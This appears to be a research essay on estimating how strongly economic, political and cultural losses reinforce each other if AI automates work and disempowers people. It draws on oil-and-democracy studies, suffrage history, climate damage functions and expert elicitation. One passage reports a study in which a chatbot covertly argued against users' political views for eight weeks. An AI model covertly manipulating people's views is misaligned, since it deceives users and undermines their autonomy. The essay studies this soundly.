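Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran that analysis and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one estimate the paper cites. Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980 and found no effect on democracy before then but a clear one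 afterwards, even with country fixed effects. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, whose own democratic gains Haber and Menaldo had taken as evidence against a curse.

Andersen and Ross find a fairly small effect. If the change came in 1984, the date that gives the larger estimate, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers democracy by 2.9 points out of 100 in the long run. In a country with an income of $10,000 per person, that implies a g of about 0.11. They think such estimates are too low because the averages include democracies, where other studies find that oil has no effect.

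| Source of the estimate | Relative coupling g | Lasting political loss, other couplings at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Haber and Menaldo, treated as no effect | 0 | 11% |
| Andersen and Ross, change in 1984 | 0.11 | 14% |
| Ross, allowing for regional differences | 0.18 | 16% |
| Ross, main version | 0.46 | 29% |
| Ross, one-year lags | 0.74 | 60% |

An honest range for this coupling therefore runs from 0 to about 0.74, before anyone has considered how AI differs from oil.

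### How much is an automated state like an oil state?

Oil states are the closest existing examples of governments that do not need their people's work. Ross's results suggest that this is part of why oil makes countries less democratic. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many people and bring the state less money, did not make countries less democratic. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced oil's estimated effect on democracy by 17%.

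But the oil evidence is mostly about people who never gained political influence, rather than people who had it and lost it. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a later review, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which leaves open whether new wealth would undo an established democracy. In the 2001 study, a new $10 billion-a-year oil field lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income is $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if its income is $8,000.

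The best historical comparison also depends on who gets the money. If AI companies keep most of the profits, the closer analogue is the oil industry before the 1970s, when Andersen and Ross find that oil had no effect on democracy. If governments own the machines or tax them heavily, the later period fits better. Ross's tax variable doesn't help to choose between the two periods because it includes taxes on company profits, so a state funded entirely by taxes on AI companies would look the same as one funded by taxes on its citizens' wages.

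Full automation would also make countries much richer, and in Ross's equation income favours democracy. A tenfold rise in income adds 2.8 points in the long run, more than the 2.1 points that Nigeria's reliance on oil takes away. Someone who applied both effects to automation would predict that it strengthens democracy, so using the oil effect alone needs a justification. One reason to leave out the income effect is that full automation would raise incomes without requiring people to do specialised work. According to the modernisation theory Ross discusses, growth leads to democracy through education and such work, which give people bargaining power.

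And even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials. On that point the oil estimates are probably too low.

### Soldiers, workers and the vote

Researchers have studied the period when most European men got the vote to estimate the political value of being needed or feared. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) tests the theory that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. Because the threat of revolution can't be measured directly, the paper uses revolutions in other countries as a proxy, since these alarmed rulers and encouraged their opponents. In Western Europe between 1820 and 1938, one more revolution abroad raised the share of men with the vote by about 2 percentage points immediately and around 30 percentage points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75%.

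The long-run figure of 30 points describes a world with an extra revolution every year, because the effect of a single revolution fades in an equation like Aidt and Jensen's. The figure also depends heavily on how much of the franchise carries over from one year to the next. One of their estimates of this carryover is 0.94, which multiplies the immediate effect by 17, but within that estimate's margin of error the multiplier could be anything from 11 to 31. Being at war raised the share of voters by 3.2 to 4.3 points, but they found no significant effect of war on the timing of reforms.

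Their model also shows how automation could remove the effect altogether. Rulers who face a credible threat prefer extending the vote to repression if

σ > [y(A) − y(D)] / (1 − β)

where σ is the cost of repression to each member of the elite, y(A) and y(D) are what that person gets each year under autocracy and under democracy, and β is the weight on next year relative to this one. Suppose democracy would cost each of them 1 unit a year and β is 0.95. Conceding then costs 20 units in total. If repression costs 25, they extend the vote, but if machines can do the work of soldiers and repression costs 10, they don't. The same threat that won people the vote in 1848 would win them nothing, and a coupling estimated from the 19th century would give no warning of it.

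Studies of mass warfare look at a different reward, higher taxes on the rich. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that when states conscripted millions of people, the public demanded that the rich pay more tax in return. A follow-up, *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), uses two centuries of data on inheritance taxes to compare changes in countries that mobilised with changes in countries that did not. It found very strong evidence that mobilisation affected these taxes and little evidence that wider voting rights did. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes similar results by Juliana Londoño Vélez for top income tax rates, based on wars in which more than 2% of the population served.

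This evidence concerns taxes, so in the three-domain model it belongs to the link from the state to the economy. Using it to estimate effects on political rights would put it in the wrong link. The finding may also not hold everywhere. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, find that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the resources to prevent it. If automation concentrates wealth, elites would have those resources just when people needed the taxes. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that comparisons between countries cannot isolate why taxes rose, and instead uses differences in First World War deaths between British localities.

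### Job losses and elections

Recent studies of lost jobs have much better data. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured how exposed the industries in each American local labour market were to Chinese imports after 2000. They isolated the import growth that came from changes in China rather than from American demand, then compared places at the 75th percentile of exposure with those at the 25th.

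The more exposed places became 11.8 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican to the House of Representatives, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 23 points. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.9 points between 2000 and 2008. The Republican share of the House vote did not rise, because Republicans gained votes in competitive districts and lost them in safe ones. So the same shock had an effect of about 12, 1 or 0 percentage points, depending on which political outcome one measures.

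None of these outcomes is a loss of influence, because people who change their vote after losing their job are still using their influence. Turnout rose by 2.6 points more in the exposed places, so if participation is the measure, the coupling from economic loss to political loss is negative. The direction of the response also depended on a county's racial makeup, with white-majority counties moving towards conservative Republicans and the others towards liberal Democrats.

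Robots are a closer match to AI than imports are. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each person's exposure by how easily robots could do the jobs that person would probably have held before automation, since robots may already have pushed some people into worse jobs. More exposed people supported the radical right more. Comparisons between regions miss some of the distress behind this support, because automation's winners and losers often live in the same area.

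### Media, chatbots and opinion

The best-known episode for the link from culture to the state is the spread of Fox News, a conservative American television channel. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared towns where cable companies had added the channel by 2000 with towns where they had not, a difference largely unrelated to local politics. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. The effect per viewer is far less certain, because the estimated share of the audience persuaded to vote Republican ranges from 3% to 28% depending on how the audience is counted.

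Autor and colleagues' data show the link in the other direction, from the economy to culture. Fox News gained 5.2 points of market share in the more exposed places. That market consisted of the three main cable news channels, which on average only 2.5% of households with a television were watching at a given time in November 2004, so the gain equals about 0.13% of those households. Multiplying the 5.2 points by the persuasion rate, as if market share were a share of the culture, would overstate the effect by a factor of forty.

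Experiments with AI systems avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly assign who talks to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

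The covert result is the relevant one for a modeller worried that assistants slowly and unnoticeably shape what people want. One point in eight weeks would come to 6.5 points a year if the effect kept building and never faded, but the experiment is too short to show whether it does. The 21-point effect can't be scaled up this way, because a second conversation might not move anyone by another 21 points. Also, a person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument has not obviously lost any influence.

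### Feedback that comparisons miss or count twice

All the studies of towns, districts and individuals measure the difference between people who were more exposed and people who were less exposed, so they miss any effect that is the same for both groups. Better data would not fix this. Suppose that imports directly reduce the political influence of people in exposed towns by 1 point, and also change national policy in a way that reduces everyone's influence by 3 points. People in exposed towns lose 4 points in total and everyone else loses 3, but the comparison shows a loss of only 1.

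Autor and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as much. They point out that the calculation counts only the effect on local votes. Imports had also changed who sat in Congress before 2016, and what those members did may have affected votes across the country.

Aidt and Jensen faced a similar choice. Researchers usually guard against misleading trends by removing whatever is common to all countries in a given year. But a revolution abroad alarms every other government at once, and fixed differences between countries and changes common to all of them explained 98% of the variation in Aidt and Jensen's simplest measure of the threat. They had to weight revolutions by distance to have enough variation left to study.

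Comparisons between whole countries have the opposite fault. Ross's estimate includes any effect that oil has on politics through culture, for example when a government uses oil money to keep independent associations from forming. The three-domain model already includes that indirect effect, so putting 0.46 into it counts the effect twice. If the other relative couplings are 0.4, a direct coupling of only 0.23 would produce Ross's 0.46, and the lasting political loss would be 18% rather than 29%.

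### Choosing the episode, choosing the answer

There are so many candidate episodes that a modeller can get almost any coupling by choosing among them. Someone who expects disempowerment can cite Saudi Arabia, while a sceptic can cite Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, finds no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. It would help if modellers wrote down what makes an episode relevant before looking at its effect size, and then kept every episode that qualified, including those where the effect has the opposite sign to the one they expected.

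We can apply an effect found in one setting to another if the conditions it depends on are the same in both, or if we know how to adjust for the difference. For oil, one condition was who received the profits, and for the vote, it was how much those in power stood to lose by using repression. A researcher can ask about such conditions under AI without knowing any coupling. The answers may matter more than the precision of the original study, because an effect can change when conditions do, just as a slope estimated under one policy can shift under another.

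Oil also provides a test of the whole method. A researcher in 1975 who wanted to predict how oil wealth would affect democracy over the next thirty years, and who calibrated the coupling to all the available data, would have estimated it at about zero. Andersen and Ross's results show that this estimate would soon have been wrong. A longer record would not have helped, because it would only have added years in which foreign companies kept the money. But the researcher could already have read in the newspapers that governments were nationalising their oil industries.

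## What happened when climate economists had to calibrate without data?

Climate economists have spent more than thirty years on a similar problem, estimating how much output the world would lose at 3°C or 6°C of warming when no modern economy has experienced either. Governments needed a figure anyway, so economists chose one and have argued over and revised it ever since.

### From warming to lost output

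An integrated assessment model joins simple models of the economy and the climate (Epoch AI's GATE applies the same idea to AI). The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed around 1990. As *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* describes it, people in the model divide their income between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. Production releases greenhouse gases, which warm the planet after a delay, and the warming reduces income. The model finds the division that makes people best off over time. Economists also use it to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in today's money, from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

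The step from warming to lost output is called the damage function. In the 2023 version of DICE it is

share of output lost = 0.003467 × T²

where T is the warming in °C since 1765. The coefficient plays the same part as a coupling strength.

DICE's damage function depends only on the current temperature, so it leaves out the effect of how fast the temperature rises. *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a Science Media Center Germany fact sheet on the costs of climate change, separates costs that last as long as the climate stays warm, such as extra cooling, from one-off adjustment costs, such as moving a factory away from a rising sea. Fast warming raises the adjustment costs because owners have to abandon buildings and equipment early. If fast automation harms politics more than slow automation does, a coupling that depends only on the size of a loss would miss the difference.

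### Where the coefficient came from

Nordhaus started with very little evidence. In 1991 he estimated that 3°C of warming would cause measurable damage to the United States equal to about 0.25% of national income. He then raised the figure to about 1% to allow for effects nobody had measured, and acknowledged that this adjustment was ad hoc. Later versions of his DICE model relied on surveys of published studies, including a 2017 survey by Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat.

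For the 2023 version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, built up the loss at 3°C from three parts:

| Source | Loss of output at 3°C |
|---|---|
| Survey of published damage studies | 1.6% |
| A separate study of climate tipping points | 1.0% |
| Judgement about effects the studies leave out | 0.5% |
| Total | 3.1% |

Only about half of the total comes from the survey, and the studies in it generally leave out extreme events, species loss and social unrest. The new coefficient is almost twice the one in the 2016 version, but a different survey would have raised it much further. Barrage and Nordhaus take damage of 9% at 3°C as a reasonable middle value from the preferred results in Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner's 2017 review of the damage literature. The two surveys therefore lead to damage curves that differ by a factor of three.

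Some economists have estimated climate damage by comparing incomes in warm and cold places today. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that each region has had centuries to adapt to its climate, and that trade evens out differences between regions in a way that will probably change as the climate does. For example, a hot country can import grain from a cool one only if the cool one still has a harvest. Comparing a fully automated world with oil states has a similar weakness. The governments of oil states can do without their citizens' work partly because they buy goods and expertise from countries where people still work, and a fully automated world would have no such countries.

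### Two curves that agree until it matters

Most of the evidence concerns modest warming, so the loss at 6°C depends on the shape of the curve. Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, compared the curve that DICE used at the time with one of his own. In DICE the loss was

1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²)

and in Weitzman's version it was

1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

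| Warming | Loss, DICE curve | Loss, Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At 2.5°C the curves differ by about 0.2% of output, far less than survey results differ from one another, so no realistic study of a world at that temperature could distinguish the curves.

Weitzman picked the 50% and 99% losses rather than estimating them from data, then solved for the two numbers in the extra term. He expected large losses because experts in one survey thought 6°C of warming would set off about three of five major tipping points, and because 12°C would expose more than half of today's population to potentially lethal heat at least once a year. But he called his two reference temperatures arbitrary and wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations. He also noted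 that economists had never intended the DICE curve for very high temperatures.

To see how the choice of curve affected policy, Weitzman assumed that consumption grows by 2% a year and that all the damage arrives at once, 150 years from now, and is permanent. He then calculated what share of consumption it would be worth giving up permanently, starting now, to avoid climate change. If greenhouse gases reached 750 parts per million, that share was close to zero with the DICE curve and 42% with his own.

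The 42% depends on Weitzman's other assumptions as well as his curve. He assumed strong risk aversion, gave future generations the same weight as the present one, and used a range of climate sensitivities with a long upper tail, like the one Roe and Baker traced to feedback. When he kept his curve but adopted Nordhaus's values for risk aversion and the weight of future generations, the 42% fell to about 1%.

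Barrage and Nordhaus report a smaller but still important effect. Under the optimal policy in DICE, the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $50 a tonne with their own curve and $124 with one based on Howard and Sterner. Their earlier draft, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), puts optimal warming in 2100 at 2.7°C with the first curve and 1.9°C with the second. The choice of curve therefore determined whether the international target of 2°C looked too strict or slightly too loose.

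The discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one, matters even more. In the final version, the social cost of carbon ranges from $32 at a rate of 5% to $485 at 1%. Barrage and Nordhaus find that different models agree quite closely when they use the same rate. At 2%, DICE gives $176, and *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* gives $185 with a separate model. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody can yet check either model against the damage from 3°C of warming.

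### Letting the data decide

In the 2010s economists increasingly turned to weather records. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel compared countries' economic growth in warmer and cooler years. In 2015 they projected that unchecked warming would leave average incomes in 2100 about 23% lower than without climate change, several times the loss in DICE.

The size of such projections depends on whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth. Suppose output falls by 0.2% in a year that is 1°C hotter than usual. If the economy catches up when the weather returns to normal, heat affects the level, and a permanent rise of 1°C keeps output 0.2% lower. If the economy never catches up, heat affects growth. Each hot year then lowers all later output by another 0.2%, and output is 15% lower after 80 years at the higher temperature. The measured effect of the first hot year is the same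 in both cases.

In terms of the three-domain model, the two sides disagree about the restoring rate. A growth effect means that nothing repairs the damage. To test for one, economists have to measure how output recovers over several later years, while many other things also affect the economy. In 2021, Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tried 800 plausible versions of the relationship between temperature and GDP, and could not tell many of them apart by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Among the best versions with growth effects, the 95% range for 2100 ran from a loss of 84% of GDP to a gain of 359%. Versions with level effects centred on losses of 1–3%.

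Comparisons between countries miss effects that all countries share, just as comparisons between towns did in the studies of Chinese imports. In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig instead used the average temperature of the whole planet and estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world GDP by about 12%. This captures worldwide effects, but there is only one global temperature a year, so it is harder to rule out that something else hurt the world economy in the warm years.

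### The estimate that depended on Uzbekistan

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, looked for more data inside countries. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, they divided countries into an average of about 20 regions each and allowed the weather to affect growth for up to ten years. They projected that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than it would be without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. For 2100, with high emissions, the projected loss was about 62%.

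These losses were about three times as large as earlier estimates. One of the journal's reviewers found the results hard to believe but eventually approved the paper. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, later used the paper in its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

In August 2025, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang traced much of the result to one country, Uzbekistan (*Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, 2025). They recalculated the result many times, leaving out a different country each time, and it hardly changed until they left out Uzbekistan, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. The projected loss then fell from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050. The dataset showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost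 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures put the country's growth over the past 40 years between −0.2% and 7.7%.

Seven years earlier, *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures* (2018) had already found 81 outliers in a similar set of national data, where chance would have produced about 7. It suggested measurement errors and the collapse of the Soviet Union as possible causes.

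Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, found a separate problem. Kotz and colleagues had treated a country's regions as independent evidence, but the regions' economies rise and fall together. After accounting for the weather, the average correlation between two regions of the same country was 0.65. At that correlation, 20 regions give only about as much information about an average as 1.5 independent ones. When Schötz allowed for this, the effect of average temperature was no longer statistically significant, and the damage under high and low emissions could not be told apart until some time after 2100, rather than from 2049.

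Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, added controls for underlying economic trends and allowed for some correlation between regions. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives their new mid-century estimate as a loss of 17%, or $32 trillion a year. Hsiang objected that they had changed the method to get back to their earlier answer. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored links between distant places in the same economic zone. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) supports his point with a growth correlation of 0.36 between EU countries that do not share a border, compared with 0.15 between neighbouring countries worldwide.

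*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, so Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025 and planned to submit a new version. The estimated mid-century loss is 6% or 17%, depending on how one repairs the analysis, and the data may be too weak to support either figure. Estimates are still changing. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner's November 2026 working paper, *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, finds that allowing for seasonal differences in warming adds about 16% to the projected damage to growth.

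### False precision or open argument?

The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that integrated assessment models are close to useless for choosing policies. He wrote that modellers can get almost any social cost of carbon by picking the discount rate and the damage function, and that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data. He later said that the models give an illusion of knowledge and precision. He thought it would be more honest to ask experts roughly how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

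Barrage and Nordhaus reply to this kind of criticism by saying that nobody builds a model to copy reality exactly. A simple model can show what people give up today for the sake of the future. It also states its assumptions, so others can change them, as Weitzman did when he added one term to the DICE curve. A government that sets a carbon tax of $20 has implicitly chosen a value for the damage, even if it never writes down a damage function.

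The retraction supports both sides. Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code, so Schötz was able to rerun their analysis and show how uncertain the result was, which nobody could have done with an expert's hunch. But by then financial planners had been using the 19% for months, and few of them would have known about the lags or the regional data behind it. Barrage and Nordhaus advise against using their curve above 4°C, which their draft calls a "warning label", but a single price per tonne doesn't include that warning.

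Pindyck is right that no damage function can be trusted at 6°C of warming, and Weitzman, who built one, agreed. This is a reason to publish results under several damage functions instead of quoting one number, but it doesn't show that relying on an unstated assumption would be better.

### What carries over to couplings

Someone calibrating a coupling could easily repeat the extrapolation error. In the symmetric three-domain model with a relative coupling of 0.2 and the usual direct push and restoring rate, losses settle at about 8%. Adding a term like Weitzman's, 0.5x⁴, to the equation for each loss x hardly moves that resting point, because at a loss of 8% the term adds only 0.002 percentage points a year. Data from societies with small losses would therefore fit the model equally well with or without the term. But if a shock took away half of people's influence, the loss would at first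 shrink by 2.5 points a year without the term and grow by 0.6 points a year with it.

Modellers could copy the way Barrage and Nordhaus break down their 3.1%. A modeller who sets the coupling from economy to state at 0.3 could say that 0.1 comes from studies of oil and 0.2 from judgement about soldiers and officials, so that critics know which part to attack. Any estimate based on oil states should also hold up when each country is left out in turn, which is easy to check.

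Schötz's criticism also applies to studies of AI and politics. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, but they share a president, a Congress and much of their media. If AI weakens people's political influence, it may do so in all of them at once, and a study that counts each county as separate evidence will report an uncertainty range that is far too narrow.

### Where the analogy fails

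Physics constrains the climate half of these models. The 1992 version of DICE projected 1.17°C of warming by 2015, close to the 1.15°C in the 2023 version. Its projection for atmospheric carbon dioxide was also within 1%, although its emissions were about 16% too high. The economic half was much less accurate. The 1992 model projected world output of $109 trillion in 2100, while the 2023 model projects $774 trillion. Part of the gap comes from a change in how economists convert currencies, but Barrage and Nordhaus still call the history of these output projections "a complete disaster". A model of human influence consists entirely of relationships like those in the economic half, and no conservation law limits how unresponsive a government can become to its citizens.

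Errors also do less harm in DICE than in a model of economic, political and cultural influence. In DICE, climate damage reduces output, which reduces emissions, so this feedback weakly opposes warming. A wrong coefficient changes the estimated loss and the optimal carbon price, but it can't make the feedback runaway. The feedback between economy, state and culture may be self-reinforcing, in which case a wrong coefficient can change the predicted loss from lasting but partial to total.

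Finally, climate economists can often avoid the most extreme extrapolation. Barrage and Nordhaus defend their curve partly by noting that warming in their scenarios stays between 1 and 4°C for the first hundred years, the range they calibrated it for. Full automation is by definition the far end of the scale, so anyone estimating couplings for it has to work in the equivalent of the range where climate economists advise against using their curve.

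## How far can expert judgement fill the gap?

Researchers could ask experts to estimate a coupling strength, as Pindyck suggested for climate catastrophes. But the experts would still be extrapolating, and nobody else could inspect their reasoning. Structured elicitation procedures make such guesses explicit enough to score and combine. They began with large engineering studies in the 1970s, and analysts have since used them for nuclear safety, food poisoning and volcanic eruptions.

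### From a coupling to a question

Experts need a question about something a person could observe, at least in principle. Nobody has observed a relative coupling g, which is a ratio of two rates. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) warns that asking about a quantity in an unfamiliar form makes the task much harder. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) suggests describing an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice, and asking for its result.

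For the coupling from economy to state, the experiment might involve 100 democracies, a random half of which automate until the labour share has halved and then keep it at that level for twenty years. Experts would estimate how many percentage points less often policy follows public opinion in the automated half than in the other half. Their answer would include effects that pass through culture, as Ross's oil estimate did, so the modeller should choose couplings that make the whole model reproduce it rather than enter it as a single coupling.

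Each expert gives three numbers, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who answers 2, 10 and 40 points thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 2 and a 5% chance that it is above 40. The experts also answer calibration questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For example, a panel on food-borne illness estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Experts aren't expected to know the answers to these questions, but their ranges should contain them about as often as the experts claim.

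### Scoring the experts

The best-known scoring method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If s_i is the fraction that actually falls in band i, p_i the expected fraction and N the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ_i s_i ln(s_i/p_i)

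and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose there are ten questions and an expert's misses are split evenly between the two ends. With two true values outside the 90% ranges, the score is about 0.83. With four outside it is 0.10, and with six it is 0.002.

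An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow relative to a broad reference range. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration has the larger effect on the weight because it varies far more between experts than information does. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

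Most experts are poorly calibrated. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions, and about three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. To check whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke's team shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if luck explained all the differences.

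Testing whether the weights improve the final answer is harder, because the quantities that matter are rarely observed. Researchers instead set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies and in 42 of the 49 in the larger collection. The gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was slightly worse. Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen found an advantage in only 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke dispute the method and some of the figures.

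Other protocols rely more on discussion. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first write down their own judgements, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion might hold. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and then privately revise their own before the analyst combines them. Discussion can expose a misunderstood question, which matters when the subject is as vague as human influence. But a confident expert can also pull the group towards a wrong answer. IDEA reduces this risk by keeping the second round private.

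### Averaging the wrong thing

Suppose three experts estimate g, which is the same for every pair of domains in the three-domain model, at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.4, which gives a lasting loss of 25%. Used separately, 0.3 gives a lasting loss of 12.5% and 0.4 gives 25%, but at 0.5 the loss keeps growing until people have lost everything. Averaging g hides that one of the three experts expects this outcome.

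The modeller should therefore run the model once for each expert and combine the outcomes. With equal weights, the chance of total loss is one in three. If scoring gave the experts weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the chance would be one in ten, so the result would depend more on the weights than on anything else in the calculation.

Averaging percentiles causes a similar error. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that g lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 0.6 and 0.7. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 0.35 to 0.45, or a lasting loss of 17% to 50%. Neither expert believes this, since the first expects a loss of 6% to 8% and the second expects a total loss. Cooke and colleagues call averaging percentiles a common and rather severe mistake, and recommend averaging the probabilities instead. In the salmonella example, the true number of positive samples was 200.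 The average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

### Experts on climate tipping points

Climate scientists have already used expert judgement to estimate something very like a matrix of couplings. *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey about five possible changes: a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts completed a computer questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities.

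Kriegler and colleagues let the experts answer with a lower and an upper probability, so that they could express both concern and ignorance. A third of the ranges they gave covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1.

For each of the 20 ordered pairs of the five changes, the experts then said whether learning that one change had begun would alter their probability for the other, and by what factor. A majority saw some effect in 12 pairs, and in 7 of those they expected one change to make the other more likely. Their estimates of the factor for the effect of Greenland's melting on an Atlantic collapse ranged from 1, meaning no effect, to 10. In the other direction, a collapse would cool Greenland and make melting less likely, by a factor of up to 10.

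Kriegler and colleagues used the individual probabilities and these factors to calculate the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes. It was at least 16% for warming of 2–4°C above the 2000 level, and at least 56% for warming above 4°C. The upper limit was 100% in both cases, so the exercise established only a minimum risk.

The evidence for individual links was limited. Between 10 and 16 experts gave probabilities for each change, and Kriegler and colleagues drew a link if at least four experts saw an effect and more experts saw one than saw none. They couldn't score the experts on past performance, because none had a record of predicting the collapse of ice sheets. Instead, they relied on the experts' ratings of their own expertise, then checked how much the results changed when each expert's weight varied between zero and twice an equal share. Varying the weights in the same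 way in the example with three experts gives a chance of total loss anywhere from zero to two in three.

### Running the links through a model

Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, turned these factors into couplings for four of the five systems, leaving out El Niño. Each system follows the equation

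dx_i/dt = (1/τ_i) × [−x_i³ + x_i + c_i + (d/10) × Σ_j s_ij (x_j + 1)]

where x is about −1 in the present state and +1 after tipping, τ is how long tipping takes, and c rises with global temperature. The link strength s comes from the expert survey, so a factor of up to 10 becomes a random value between 1 and 10. The overall coupling d multiplies every link. The experts had said nothing about d, so Wunderling and colleagues varied it from 0, where the systems ignore one another, to 1, where the links matter as much as each system's own dynamics. They also varied the temperature, the tipping thresholds and the direction of two disputed links, which came to about 3.7 million runs.

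The next table shows what happened in the runs with up to 2°C of warming since pre-industrial times.

| Highest coupling allowed | No tipping | One system tips alone | Two or more tip together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 56% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 39% |

At least one system tipped in 61% of the runs, whatever the coupling, because warming alone pushed the most sensitive system over its threshold. The coupling determined whether others followed. Likewise, a panel confident about AI's direct effect on the economy could predict the first losses of human influence but not whether they would spread.

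Wunderling and colleagues describe their model as a way to generate hypotheses rather than predictions, and the percentages are shares of runs, not probabilities. The runs do suggest that a precise estimate of d is most useful below about 0.2. The average temperature at which the Atlantic circulation tips falls steeply as d rises to 0.2, then hardly changes. According to the equation, if the Greenland link has its maximum strength of 10, the loss of Greenland's ice is enough to tip the Atlantic circulation without any direct effect from warming once d exceeds about 0.19, so a stronger coupling can't do much more.

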